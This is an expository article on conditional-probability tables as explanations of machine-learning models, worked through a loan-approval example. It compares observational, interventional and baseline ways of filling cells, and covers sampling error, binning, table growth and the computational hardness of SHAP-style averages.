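# Tables of outcome probabilities for combinations of inputs, and their limits as explanations of complex models

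## What a table of outcome probabilities contains

A conditional-probability table lists combinations of conditions and gives the probability of an outcome for each. For example, it might give the chance of a disease given the results of two tests, or the chance that a bank approves a loan given an applicant's job and debts. In machine learning, people also use such tables to explain models whose inner calculations are too large for anyone to follow. They vary a few inputs, record how often each outcome occurs, and list the results row by row. How much of the model the table explains depends partly on what its numbers mean and where they came from.

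Pearson (1904), in *On Contingency and its Relation to Association and Normal Correlation*, described a table of roughly this shape as the usual way to handle attributes that cannot be measured on a scale. One sorts a population by two attributes into s columns and t rows, then counts the members in each of the s × t compartments. The simplest table has four compartments, as when one sorts smallpox cases by whether the patient had a vaccination scar and whether the patient recovered. For the coat colours of horses and dogs, Pearson used up to 25 classes for each attribute. He used "contingency" for the degree to which the counts depart from those expected if the two attributes were independent, and statisticians still call a table of such counts a contingency table. Dividing each count by its row total gives conditional probabilities, such as the share of scarred patients who recovered.

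The term "conditional-probability table" is used in the study of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, objected to the textbook idea that reasoning under uncertainty has to begin with one table covering every combination of propositions. He argued that people's knowledge consists of relations within small clusters of related propositions. In his networks, an arrow stands for a direct influence, and each variable needs probabilities only for the combinations of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Darwiche (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, gives an example with six yes-or-no variables, one of which is a fire alarm. The alarm's parents are fire and tampering, and one entry in its table is 0.99, the probability that the alarm sounds given a fire and no tampering. The six variables have 64 joint combinations,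 and the small tables, together with the independence assumptions that the arrows express, determine the probability of all 64. Darwiche writes that the numbers in the tables can come from somebody's judgement, the formal design of a system, or data, but an entry does not show which of these it came from.

### The loan example

An imaginary bank has a model that takes three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job (J), high debt (D), and a guarantor (G). The model returns a probability of approval. In the table below, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The last two columns describe a population of 1,000 applicants.

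| J | D | G | Probability of approval | Applicants | Expected approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 250 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 350 | 280 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 50 | 40 |

Job, debt and guarantor are the *factors*. A factor is an input, or an aspect of the input, that varies across the table. A *cell* is one combination of values of all the factors, together with its outcome probability. Each row here is one cell. A *full table* has a cell for every possible combination. Three yes-or-no factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number.

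Each cell gives the probability of approval under one set of conditions. For an applicant with a job, high debt and no guarantor, the probability of approval is 0.30, which statisticians write as P(approval | J=1, D=1, G=0) = 0.30, where the vertical bar means "given". The model can only approve or deny, so the probability of denial for the same applicant is 0.70, and the table can leave it out. This model has no other inputs, so the eight probabilities describe its behaviour completely. A real lending model might also use income, address and payment history, and a table with three factors would then have to average over these other inputs in some way.

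Every number in the fourth column is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. A *marginal probability* ignores the other variables. In this population, the marginal probability of having a job is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and that of approval is 502.5/1,000, or about 0.50. The probability that an applicant both has a job and gets approval is 440/1,000 = 0.44. Dividing this by the marginal probability of having a job gives the conditional probability of approval given a job, 0.44/0.60, or about 0.73.

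Of the 502.5 expected approvals, 440 go to people with jobs, so the probability of having a job given approval is 0.88. This describes who gets loans, and it is easy to confuse with 0.73, the probability that the model approves someone who has a job.

### Collapsing rows, and what goes missing

Eight rows are few enough to read, but readers usually want something shorter. A *pattern* is a row that fixes some factors and has a wildcard (*) in place of each of the others. The pattern (1, *, *) covers everyone with a job, whatever their debt and whether or not they have a guarantor. Explanation tables, which come from database research, are short lists of patterns. A pattern's approval rate is the total of the expected approvals in the cells it covers, divided by the number of applicants in those cells.

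| Pattern (J, D, G) | Applicants | Expected approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, *, *) | 600 | 440 | 0.73 |
| (0, *, *) | 400 | 62.5 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0, *) | 450 | 370 | 0.82 |
| (1, 1, *) | 150 | 70 | 0.47 |

The top two rows make up a complete smaller table with job as its only factor: approval is 0.73 with a job and 0.16 without. Nobody could have worked these figures out from the eight probabilities alone. The calculation also needs the applicant counts, which are facts about the population and no part of the model. In symbols,

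P(approval | J=1) = Σ P(approval | J=1, D=d, G=g) × P(D=d, G=g | J=1),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of debt and guarantor. The collapsed rate is thus a weighted average of the rates in the cells, and the weights are the shares of job-holders who fall in each cell.

The 0.73 for people with jobs is an average, so it loses the differences among them. In the full table, their probabilities range from 0.30 to 0.90, and none of them is 0.73. The 0.47 for people with jobs and high debt is also an average, of 100 people at 0.30 and 50 people at 0.80.

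The collapsed figures would also change if different people applied, even if the model stayed the same. If 125 applicants fell into each of the eight cells, the probability of approval would be 0.70 with a job and 0.26 without, and the difference would shrink from 0.58 to 0.44. The original difference is larger because three quarters of the job-holders have low debt, while three quarters of the people without jobs have high debt, so part of the apparent effect of a job is due to debt.

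The collapsed table also fits many different models. For example, a second model could ignore debt and guarantors, approving every applicant who has a job with probability 0.733 and everyone else with probability 0.156. It would yield the same two-row table on the original 1,000 applicants, but it would give a person with a job, high debt and no guarantor a far better chance of approval than the first model does. *Analysis of 3-way contingency tables*, a teaching text from the London School of Economics, explains that the counts in a two-way table could split into three-way tables in many ways, and that the only way to find out the effect of controlling for a further variable is to control for it.

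A difference between two groups in combined data can disappear or reverse when the data are split further. In the text's figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, five departments together admitted 36.8% of the men who applied and 27.1% of the women, but there was no statistically significant difference within any one department. Women had more often applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. In a British health survey, 76.1% of the women who had smoked were still alive after twenty years, against 68.6% of those who had never smoked, but the non-smokers had the better survival rate in five of the seven age groups. Their overall rate was lower because they were older on average.

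Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise only when the groups being compared differ in their make-up (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). If smokers and non-smokers had the same spread of ages, both averages would use the same weights, so an advantage that held in every age group would also hold overall.

### Tables of records and tables of a model

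Each probability in the loan table is the model's output for that combination of inputs. A table with the same rows and columns could instead show how often applicants with each combination were approved, counted from last year's files. The two tables could differ even if the bank followed the model in every case. Based on the model, one would expect ten approvals among 50 applicants with no job, low debt and no guarantor, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. If loan officers sometimes overruled the model, the records would reflect that too. The model can also return an output for a combination that no applicant had, while the table of records would have no entry for it.

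US mortgage lending has examples of both. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 denial rates from lenders' reports for one common type of home loan: 16.6% for Black applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% for Asian applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic White applicants. This is a table of records with a single factor. The groups also differ in income, debt and many other ways, but according to earlier research that the paper cites, disparities remain after accounting for the main financial measures.

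In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied and ran four small open-source language models on two versions of each. One version kept the applicant's real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group. The other substituted figures from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Everything about the applicant stayed the same. For applications from largely Hispanic neighbourhoods of New York State, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference anywhere. Lenders' files could not have provided these figures, because the lenders had denied all the original applications and never saw the altered ones.

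When there are only a few factors, researchers can fill a full table for a model by testing every combination. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, combined five two-valued attributes of a fictional loan applicant (gender, race, age, citizenship and education) into 32 profiles and had 18 language models rate each profile ten times. Income, savings and credit score were the same in every profile. The outcome was a score from 0 to 100, not a probability, but the results have the layout of a full table.

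Chupilkin then collapsed the table by averaging over age, citizenship and the 18 models. Of the eight remaining groups, White men without degrees had the lowest average score, 75.87, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 2.94 points above them. The experimenter had fixed the mix of profiles so that each counted equally. Who actually applies for loans therefore doesn't affect these averages, but they also don't describe any actual pool of applicants. Averaging over models also hid that one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, gave Black applicants lower credit scores than White applicants, although Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher overall.

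A lender might also tabulate a third outcome, whether borrowers repaid. A model's output can be a forecast of repayment, and readers may mistake a table of these forecasts for a table of actual repayment. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. About 42.5% of the studies treated the scores as evidence about real outcomes, such as what customers prefer. These methods score inputs rather than tabulate combinations, but anyone who reads a model's table can make the same mistake.

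The kind of explanation someone needs depends on their purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down with a biologist looking for the genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to understand that particular model, even if it is flawed, while the biologist uses a model only to learn about cells.

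### What people want from such a table

The most modest use of such a table is to describe what a model does. For a mortgage model, it can show how often the model approves applicants at each credit score, and whether that rate changes with the applicant's name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which a language model's approval rates rose with credit scores from about 600 upwards and were the same for typically Black and typically White names. The version of Gemma-3-12B that had only its initial training approved every application, so every cell in its table would have the same entry. The paper's title, which contrasts outputs with internals, hints at a more demanding standard. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), summary statistics may be about all one can offer as a pure explanation of data, but an explanation of a model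 should give people a truthful and accurate understanding of how it functions.

People also want to predict new cases. With the loan table, they can look up a new applicant who has a job, high debt and a guarantor, find a probability of 0.80, and then check how it changes without the guarantor. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) similarly describes simplified models as a do-it-yourself kit that lets a trained user predict a complex system's decisions, ask "what if" questions and see where the system might fail.

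The table is also meant to reveal interactions. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several factors and the sum of their separate effects, measured on a stated scale. For example, a guarantor raises the probability of approval from 0.80 to 0.90 for a job-holder with low debt, but from 0.30 to 0.80 for one with high debt. A list of each factor's average effect would not show this difference, and showing it is a large part of the reason to tabulate combinations.

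Finally, people draw causal conclusions from these tables. *Toward Interpretable and Actionable Data Analysis with Explanations and Causality* (Roy, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of statements meant to clarify the causes, context or consequences of observed facts. In Roy's database research, these statements are often conditions on attributes that pick out a group of records, much like the patterns above. Estimating the effect of a treatment is a separate task with its own methods, but readers of a table do not always distinguish the two. For example, a table might show an applicant with high debt and no job a probability of 0.05 without a guarantor and 0.40 with one. The applicant may look for a guarantor, relying on a claim about the model. The bank's managers may conclude from the same two rows that guarantors make loans safer, which is a claim about borrowers.

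## How the cells of a model's table are filled

Most models take more inputs than a table can show. Even with the loan model, anyone who tabulates approval by job alone must choose how to handle debt and guarantors, and the figures depend on that choice.

Below, f(j, d, g) is the model's probability of approval for an applicant with those values of job, debt and guarantor. For example, f(1, 0, 0) = 0.80.

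### Three ways to fill a cell

*Observational filling* averages the model's outputs over the applicants who happen to have the stated value. The cell for J=j is then

Σ f(j, d, g) × P(D=d, G=g | J=j),

the same weighted average that gave the collapsed figures of 0.73 with a job and 0.16 without.

*Interventional filling* takes all 1,000 applicants, sets the job entry to j for every one of them, leaves their other entries alone, and averages the outputs:

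Σ f(j, d, g) × P(D=d, G=g).

Only the weights differ. They are now the shares of each combination in the whole population.

*Baseline filling* holds the other inputs at a single reference case, here low debt and no guarantor, instead of averaging over them. The cell is then f(j, 0, 0).

The next table shows the model's outputs for each combination of debt and guarantor, with the weights for the two averages.

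| D | G | Output with job | Output without job | Difference | Share of all applicants | Share of those with a job | Share of those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 15% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 35% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Setting everyone's job entry to yes gives 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.64, and setting it to no gives 0.20. The interventional effect of a steady job is therefore 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44. The observational effect is 0.73 − 0.16, which comes to 0.58 when calculated from the unrounded values, and the baseline effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

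All three figures are correct answers to different questions. Suppose the bank wants to forecast how many of its 600 applicants with jobs will get a loan. The observational figure, 0.73, gives the right number, 440. The interventional figure, 0.64, would give 384, because it is calculated as if 45% of these applicants had high debt, as in the whole population, when only 25% do.

An auditor may instead want to know how much the job entry itself changes the output. For this, 0.58 is too high, because part of it is due to debt. Interventional filling compares the 1,000 applicants with themselves, so debts and guarantors are identical on both sides. The resulting 0.44 is the average of the four differences in the table, weighted by the population shares.

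For an applicant with low debt and no guarantor, the baseline case, changing the job entry changes the outcome probability by 0.60. For an applicant with high debt and no guarantor, the same change makes a difference of 0.25, so a baseline result may be far off for applicants unlike the baseline case.

Even the interventional average can be too broad. If all 400 applicants without jobs entered one on the form, and nothing else changed, their approval rate would rise from 0.16 to 0.50. This is well below 0.73, and also below 0.64, because these applicants have more debt than the population as a whole. The calculation also does not allow for a real job possibly helping people pay off their debts. Setting an input by hand leaves out any indirect effect it has through other inputs, according to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026).

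### Partial dependence and the choice of baseline

Interventional filling is better known from graphs than from tables. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed plotting a model's average output against one or two of its inputs, and called the result partial dependence. He wanted to interpret models made of many small decision trees, but the method works for any model that one can run. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), such a plot shows what the model would predict on average if a feature had a specific value for everyone.

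For several factors at once, the calculation is the same. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, write it as

(1/N) Σ f(s, rᵢ),

where s is the combination of values for the cell, rᵢ is the rest of record i, and the sum runs over all N records. A table with two rows and 1,000 records thus takes 2,000 runs of the model. Baseline filling would take two. Common software really does run the model once per record and cell, which is slow for large data. For models built from decision trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found a shortcut that was up to 100,000 times faster on 400,000 records.

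Friedman also considered observational averaging and rejected it. If a factor only adds its own term to the output, partial dependence recovers that term exactly, apart from a constant. The observational average mixes in the effects of any other inputs that are dependent on the factor. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of methods for scoring inputs, that in general the two methods fill the cells with the same values only if the inputs are independent of each other.

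Baseline filling needs a reference case, and there is often no obvious one. Sarpong and Commey list common choices such as setting every input to zero, using the population mean, and drawing reference cases from the data. Averaging over cases drawn from the data turns baseline filling into interventional filling. The mean is awkward for yes-or-no inputs because nobody has the mean values, which in the loan population are 0.45 for debt and 0.25 for guarantor. The all-zero case has low debt and no guarantor, a common combination, but only because of how the form codes the answers. If the bank had recorded "low debt" instead of "high debt", the all-zero case would be a person with high debt, and the effect of a job would be 0.25 instead of 0.60.

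### An input the model never reads

Suppose the application form also asks whether the applicant has a home phone (H), but the model doesn't use the answer. Of people with jobs, 90% have a home phone, compared with 30% of people without jobs. Within each group, having a phone is unrelated to debt and guarantors.

There are then 540 phone owners with a job and 120 without one. Observational filling gives an approval rate of (540 × 0.733 + 120 × 0.156)/660 = 0.63 for people with a phone. For the 340 people without a phone, 60 of whom have a job, it gives 0.26. Interventional filling gives 0.50 in both cells, because changing the phone entry doesn't change the model's output for anyone. The phone also makes no difference with baseline filling.

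In the observational table, the approval rate is 0.37 higher for applicants with phones because more of them have jobs. A reader who took the table as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that having a phone raises the probability of approval by 0.37. Adding job as a second factor would make the difference disappear. The table would then show 0.73 for people with jobs and 0.16 for people without, whether or not they had a phone.

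The same problem arises with real data. Much of the research on it concerns Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. Calculating them requires the model's average output when only some inputs are known, for every subset of the inputs. Each of these averages is a cell of a table, so the arguments about how to calculate them also apply to tables. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten inputs. With observational averages, the seven unused inputs also got non-zero scores. They point out that in a fairness review, someone who had made sure that a model does not use a certain feature might still be led to believe that it does.

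Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether a person will die within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation, observational averaging gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. They suggest that this effect can expose a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic, although they concede that a simple check of correlations could also find this dependence.

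A lender that wants to show its model does not use an applicant's race needs an interventional table. A regulator that wants to know whether approval rates differ by race, for whatever reason, needs an observational one, because the rates can differ even when the cells of the interventional table are equal.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

The usual name for the dispute over filling, "true to the model" versus "true to the data", comes from the title of a paper by Chen and colleagues. Interventional filling is called true to the model because it reflects what this particular model does with its inputs, while observational filling is called true to the data because it also reflects how the inputs occur together in the population.

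Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued for interventional filling in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a fact about a person, such as having a job, from the entry that goes into the program. We may not know how jobs, debts and phones affect each other in the world, but the entries certainly cause the output, and each can be changed without changing the others. Their simplest example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal in the data, where the output is the first input. Observational filling gives the second input a table of 1 and 0, the same as the first, while interventional filling gives it 0.5 and 0.5.

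SHAP's designers defined its scores with observational averages, but approximated them with interventional averages, which were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should have been defined with interventional averages in the first place, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation were therefore making the scores worse.

The usual objection to interventional filling is that it runs the model on cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy entries would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates.

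Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The true outcome depended on only one input, but a second input was strongly correlated with the first. The forest learned this roughly correctly where there were data. In the corners where one input was high and the other low, there were almost no training cases, so each tree used cases from one neighbouring region or another, and the forest's output depended on both inputs. In a larger simulation with ten inputs, they scored each input by shuffling its values and measuring how much accuracy fell. In forests and neural networks, two correlated inputs scored higher than three others that had exactly the same true effect. Linear models gave the correct ranking, because a straight line extends in the same way into regions without data.

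Every cell in the loan table has at least 50 applicants, so the problem is mild. But if nobody without a job had both low debt and a guarantor, the 0.40 in that cell would be pure extrapolation. Interventional filling would still give it a weight of about 10%, because that is the share of applicants who have low debt, a guarantor and a job.

A defender of interventional filling can reply that the forest does use both inputs in those corners, and that its output there is a fact about the model. That output matters if anyone might submit such a case, and a loan applicant might well enter an unusual combination. The reply is weaker for pregnant men, and it does not help someone who wants to learn about the world or about how the model treats ordinary cases.

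Observational filling has its own difficulties. It needs the distribution of the remaining inputs given the stated ones, which is usually unknown and has to be approximated. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attempts to find a good approximation. Any errors in the approximation end up in the explanation, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes. A cruder alternative is to average only over records that resemble the case being explained. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, does this with the nearest training records, though he uses interventional replacement by default and thinks the right choice depends on the purpose.

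Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion and tested it on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's inputs by interventional and by observational scores. They then changed up to ten inputs to the population average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. The loan test is somewhat circular, since interventional scores measure how the output changes when inputs are changed by hand. But a rejected applicant wants to make the same kind of change, so the test still supports the claim about purpose.

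Tables can also be filled for prediction, where the evidence is more mixed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tried to rebuild models' outputs by adding up the separate effects that an explanation gives for each input. They proved that partial dependence is the best basis for such a sum when the inputs are independent. On real data, where inputs were dependent, SHAP scores did better. As a control, they added up plain averages of the model's output for each value of an input, which is observational filling one factor at a time. This did worse than every explanation method. The loan example suggests why. The observational effect of a job already includes part of the effect of debt, so adding a separate table for debt would count that part twice. However, 0.73 is still the best forecast for someone who knows only that an applicant has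 a job.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends checking which inputs are dependent and interpreting those together, which can also reduce the disagreement between the two fillings. In the loan example, job and debt are the strongly related inputs. If both are factors and only the guarantor is averaged over, the two fillings differ by at most 0.05 in any cell, compared with 0.09 when job is the only factor. In the full table the two fillings are identical because no inputs are left to average over.

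It is less clear how much the choice of filling helps the people who use explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, charts of Shapley scores computed with eight different fillings. In 3,735 case reviews, none of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate. Participants found the scores clearest when the filling drew each remaining input separately, which breaks every link between the inputs and so tends to produce less realistic cases. Observational scores raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but the extra confidence was unwarranted because accuracy did not improve.

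### The sampling error of a cell

The loan model returns a probability, so one run fills the cell for each combination of inputs. Other models return only a decision. A language model acting as a loan officer, for example, may write "approve" or "deny", and its answer to the same application can change from run to run. The cell then holds the share of approvals in n runs.

Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1−p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The standard error, a measure of how far the observed share typically lies from p, is the square root of the result:

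√(p(1−p)/n).

With 100 runs and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so an observed share between 0.40 and 0.60 would be unremarkable. With ten runs, the standard error would be 0.16. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so 400 runs give 0.025. Errors are smaller when p is near 0 or 1. For 100 runs at p = 0.05, the error is 0.022, but this is large relative to p.

The standard error formula is misleading if all runs agree. After 100 denials in a row, the observed share of approvals is 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0. But a model that approves 3% of the time would also produce 100 denials in a row about one time in twenty.

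The formula also applies to tables of records, where n is the number of people in the cell. For the 50 applicants with no job, low debt and no guarantor, p is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.057, or about three approvals. In observational filling, every additional factor divides the same records among more cells and raises this error. Interventional filling can use all the records for every cell.

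If a researcher uses only a sample of the records for interventional filling, the error in each cell depends on how the runs are spread across records. If the model returned only decisions, running 100 randomly chosen records once each would give the cell of 0.64 for applicants with a job a standard error of 0.048. Running five records 20 times each also takes 100 runs, but the standard error would be 0.12, because five applicants are a poor sample of the population's debts and guarantors. More runs on the same five would not correct this. Comparing cells adds their errors, which is a particular problem for estimates of interactions.

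### Cutting a continuous input into bands

A table can hold only a limited number of rows, so whoever builds it has to group inputs such as age, income or debt into bands. The loan example already divides debt into two bands, so somebody must have chosen the line between low and high.

When a table groups the values of an input into bands, each cell shows the average probability for everyone in its band. For example, a model might approve applicants with probability 0.90 if their debt payments are below 40% of their income, and with probability 0.10 otherwise. A table with a band from 30% to 50% would show 0.50 if applicants are evenly spread across the band, and 0.70 if three quarters of them are below 40%. No applicant has either probability, and the table doesn't show the sudden drop at 40%. Two bands that meet at 40% would show the drop exactly.

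Interventional filling also requires choosing a specific number to enter for each band. Entering the midpoint, 40%, would give 0.10 for the whole band. Drawing from the values that applicants in the band actually have would give 0.50 or 0.70, as above. The table's maker should therefore state which method they used.

Without bands, observational filling fails for continuous inputs because few records share exactly the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data, which made every value unique. Fixing any one input then left only the patient being explained, so all ten inputs received identical scores. To avoid this, they counted patients as matching if their values were within a cut-off, and tried 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The scores changed with the cut-off, and the researchers had no principled way to choose one.

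Wider bands contain more records, so they have less sampling error, but they average over more varied cases. With 1,000 applicants and p near 0.5, the standard error is 0.035 in each of five bands with equal numbers of records, and 0.07 in each of twenty. Selbæk and Hammer used twenty bands with equal numbers of records and at least ten records in each, but did not test how other settings would change their results. Evenly spaced values are riskier than bands with equal numbers of records. According to *General Pitfalls*, they can include values that hardly occur, even if the inputs are independent. Friedman marked every tenth of the data along the bottom of his plots to show where cases were scarce. A table can show this with a column for the number of records in each band.

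Models built from decision trees split inputs at fixed thresholds, and the output cannot change as an input moves between one threshold and the next. Wettenstein and colleagues use these thresholds to draw partial dependence plots that are exact for every possible value of an input. A table could use the same thresholds as the edges of its bands without losing information about that input, but a model with many trees may have far more thresholds than a readable table has rows.

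## How tables grow as inputs are added

A full table has one cell for each combination of its factors' values, so the number of cells is the product of the number of values each factor can take. If the bank split debt into five bands and added income in four bands, the table would have 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 cells. A table with n yes-or-no factors has 2ⁿ cells.

| Yes-or-no factors | Cells | Average records per cell, given a million records |
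|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 977 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.0009 |

With ten factors, a million records would give an average cell a standard error of at most 0.016. With 20 factors, the same records would average about one per cell. A single record is either an approval or a denial, so the cell would show 1 or 0 whatever the true probability.

Many cells would have no records. If every combination were equally likely, chance would leave about 39% of the cells empty, or roughly 400,000. Real records are less evenly spread, which leaves even more cells empty in a large table. In the loan population, for example, the most common combination has 350 applicants and the rarest ones have 50. Collecting more data is a slow remedy because each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of records needed.

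Factors with more values make the table grow faster. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that each have ten settings, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Wildcards add more possible rows. With 20 yes-or-no factors, each factor can be yes, no or a wildcard, which allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, patterns, so explanation tables have to select a few of them.

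### Storing, filling and reading the cells

These tables are rarely too large to store. At eight bytes per probability, a table for 20 yes-or-no factors takes about 8 megabytes, and one for 30 takes 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Filling the cells can take a lot of computation. Suppose a lending model's table covers 20 two-valued inputs, which gives about a million cells, and the model also has other inputs. If interventional filling averages each cell over 1,000 records, the table takes about a billion runs, or twelve days at a thousandth of a second each. A language model that returns only a decision might need 100 runs per cell to estimate each probability. At one second per run, a table of the same size would take more than three years, although many runs could be done at once. Adding ten more two-valued inputs to either table would multiply its number of runs and total running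 time by 1,024.

Faster arithmetic does not reduce the number of subset averages needed. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calculates interaction scores for a single prediction from the same subset averages that Shapley values require. Existing software built a matrix with a row and a column for every subset, and it failed at 20 inputs, where the matrix has about a trillion entries. *TT-FSI* avoids the matrix and finishes in under ten seconds at that size. But it still has to read all the million or so averages, which someone must first obtain from the model.

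As inputs are added, a table usually becomes too long for a person to read before it becomes too large for a computer to process. At one row per second, a table of ten yes-or-no factors takes 17 minutes to read, one of 20 factors takes twelve days, and one of 30 factors takes 34 years. Chupilkin averaged even a table of 32 loan profiles into eight groups. A computer can search a large table for the reader, but the reader then sees only a summary.

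### Exact averages over all combinations

A table with few rows can still require a lot of calculation. If a model has 31 yes-or-no inputs and the table shows only one of them, each cell is an average over about a billion combinations of the other 30. For some models, a shortcut gives the exact average without going through every combination.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) works out which common models have such a shortcut when the inputs are independent. For linear regression, entering the average of each input gives the average output. In a decision tree, every combination of inputs ends at exactly one leaf, so the average can be found by multiplying each leaf's output by the probability of reaching it and adding up the results. A tree with 100 leaves needs 100 terms, however many combinations there are. If a model adds up the outputs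 of many trees, its average is the sum of the trees' averages.

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as linear regression does, but the sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which is then converted to a probability. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve, so the shortcut for linear regression doesn't work here. The probability at the average log-odds generally differs from the average probability. For example, suppose an input is equally likely to make the log-odds 0 or 4. The two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, with an average of 0.74, whereas the average log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.88.

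Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that calculating the exact average output of a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems, such as finding how many ways a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. No known method solves every case of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Calculating the average output of a neural network with S-shaped activation functions is at least as hard, because a single unit of such a network is a logistic regression.

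The same paper shows that, for independent inputs, exact SHAP scores are about as hard to calculate as the model's average. A score combines averages for every subset of the inputs, but the weight of each subset depends only on its size, so it is enough to know the total for each size. With n other inputs, recalculating the model's average under n + 1 different sets of input probabilities gives n + 1 equations, which can be solved for these totals.

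If the inputs are dependent, computing time also depends on how one fills the cells. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared the three ways of filling them in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, a computer can calculate baseline and interventional scores exactly in polynomial time, even if the inputs are distributed as in real records. Observational scores are computationally hard for the same models. Each observational average takes only one pass through the records, so the difficulty comes from combining so many averages.

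Exact scores are also hard to compute for tree ensembles that decide by majority vote, because the result no longer splits into a sum over trees. They are hard to compute for neural networks too. Even baseline scores are hard to compute for both kinds of model, although each baseline cell takes only one run of the model.

The shape of a network can affect how long its interventional scores take to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. The scores take polynomial time to compute if the network's width, roughly the number of units per layer, stays below a fixed limit. Limiting the number of layers does not help. This result is of little use for large language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide and whose weights are not restricted to two values.

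However, these proofs all concern exact answers in the worst case, and a table with two decimal places needs only approximate ones. Averaging a model's probabilities over 10,000 randomly drawn combinations gives any interventional cell a standard error of at most 0.005, no matter how many inputs the model has. The number of cells is therefore a bigger practical problem than the difficulty of computing any one cell.

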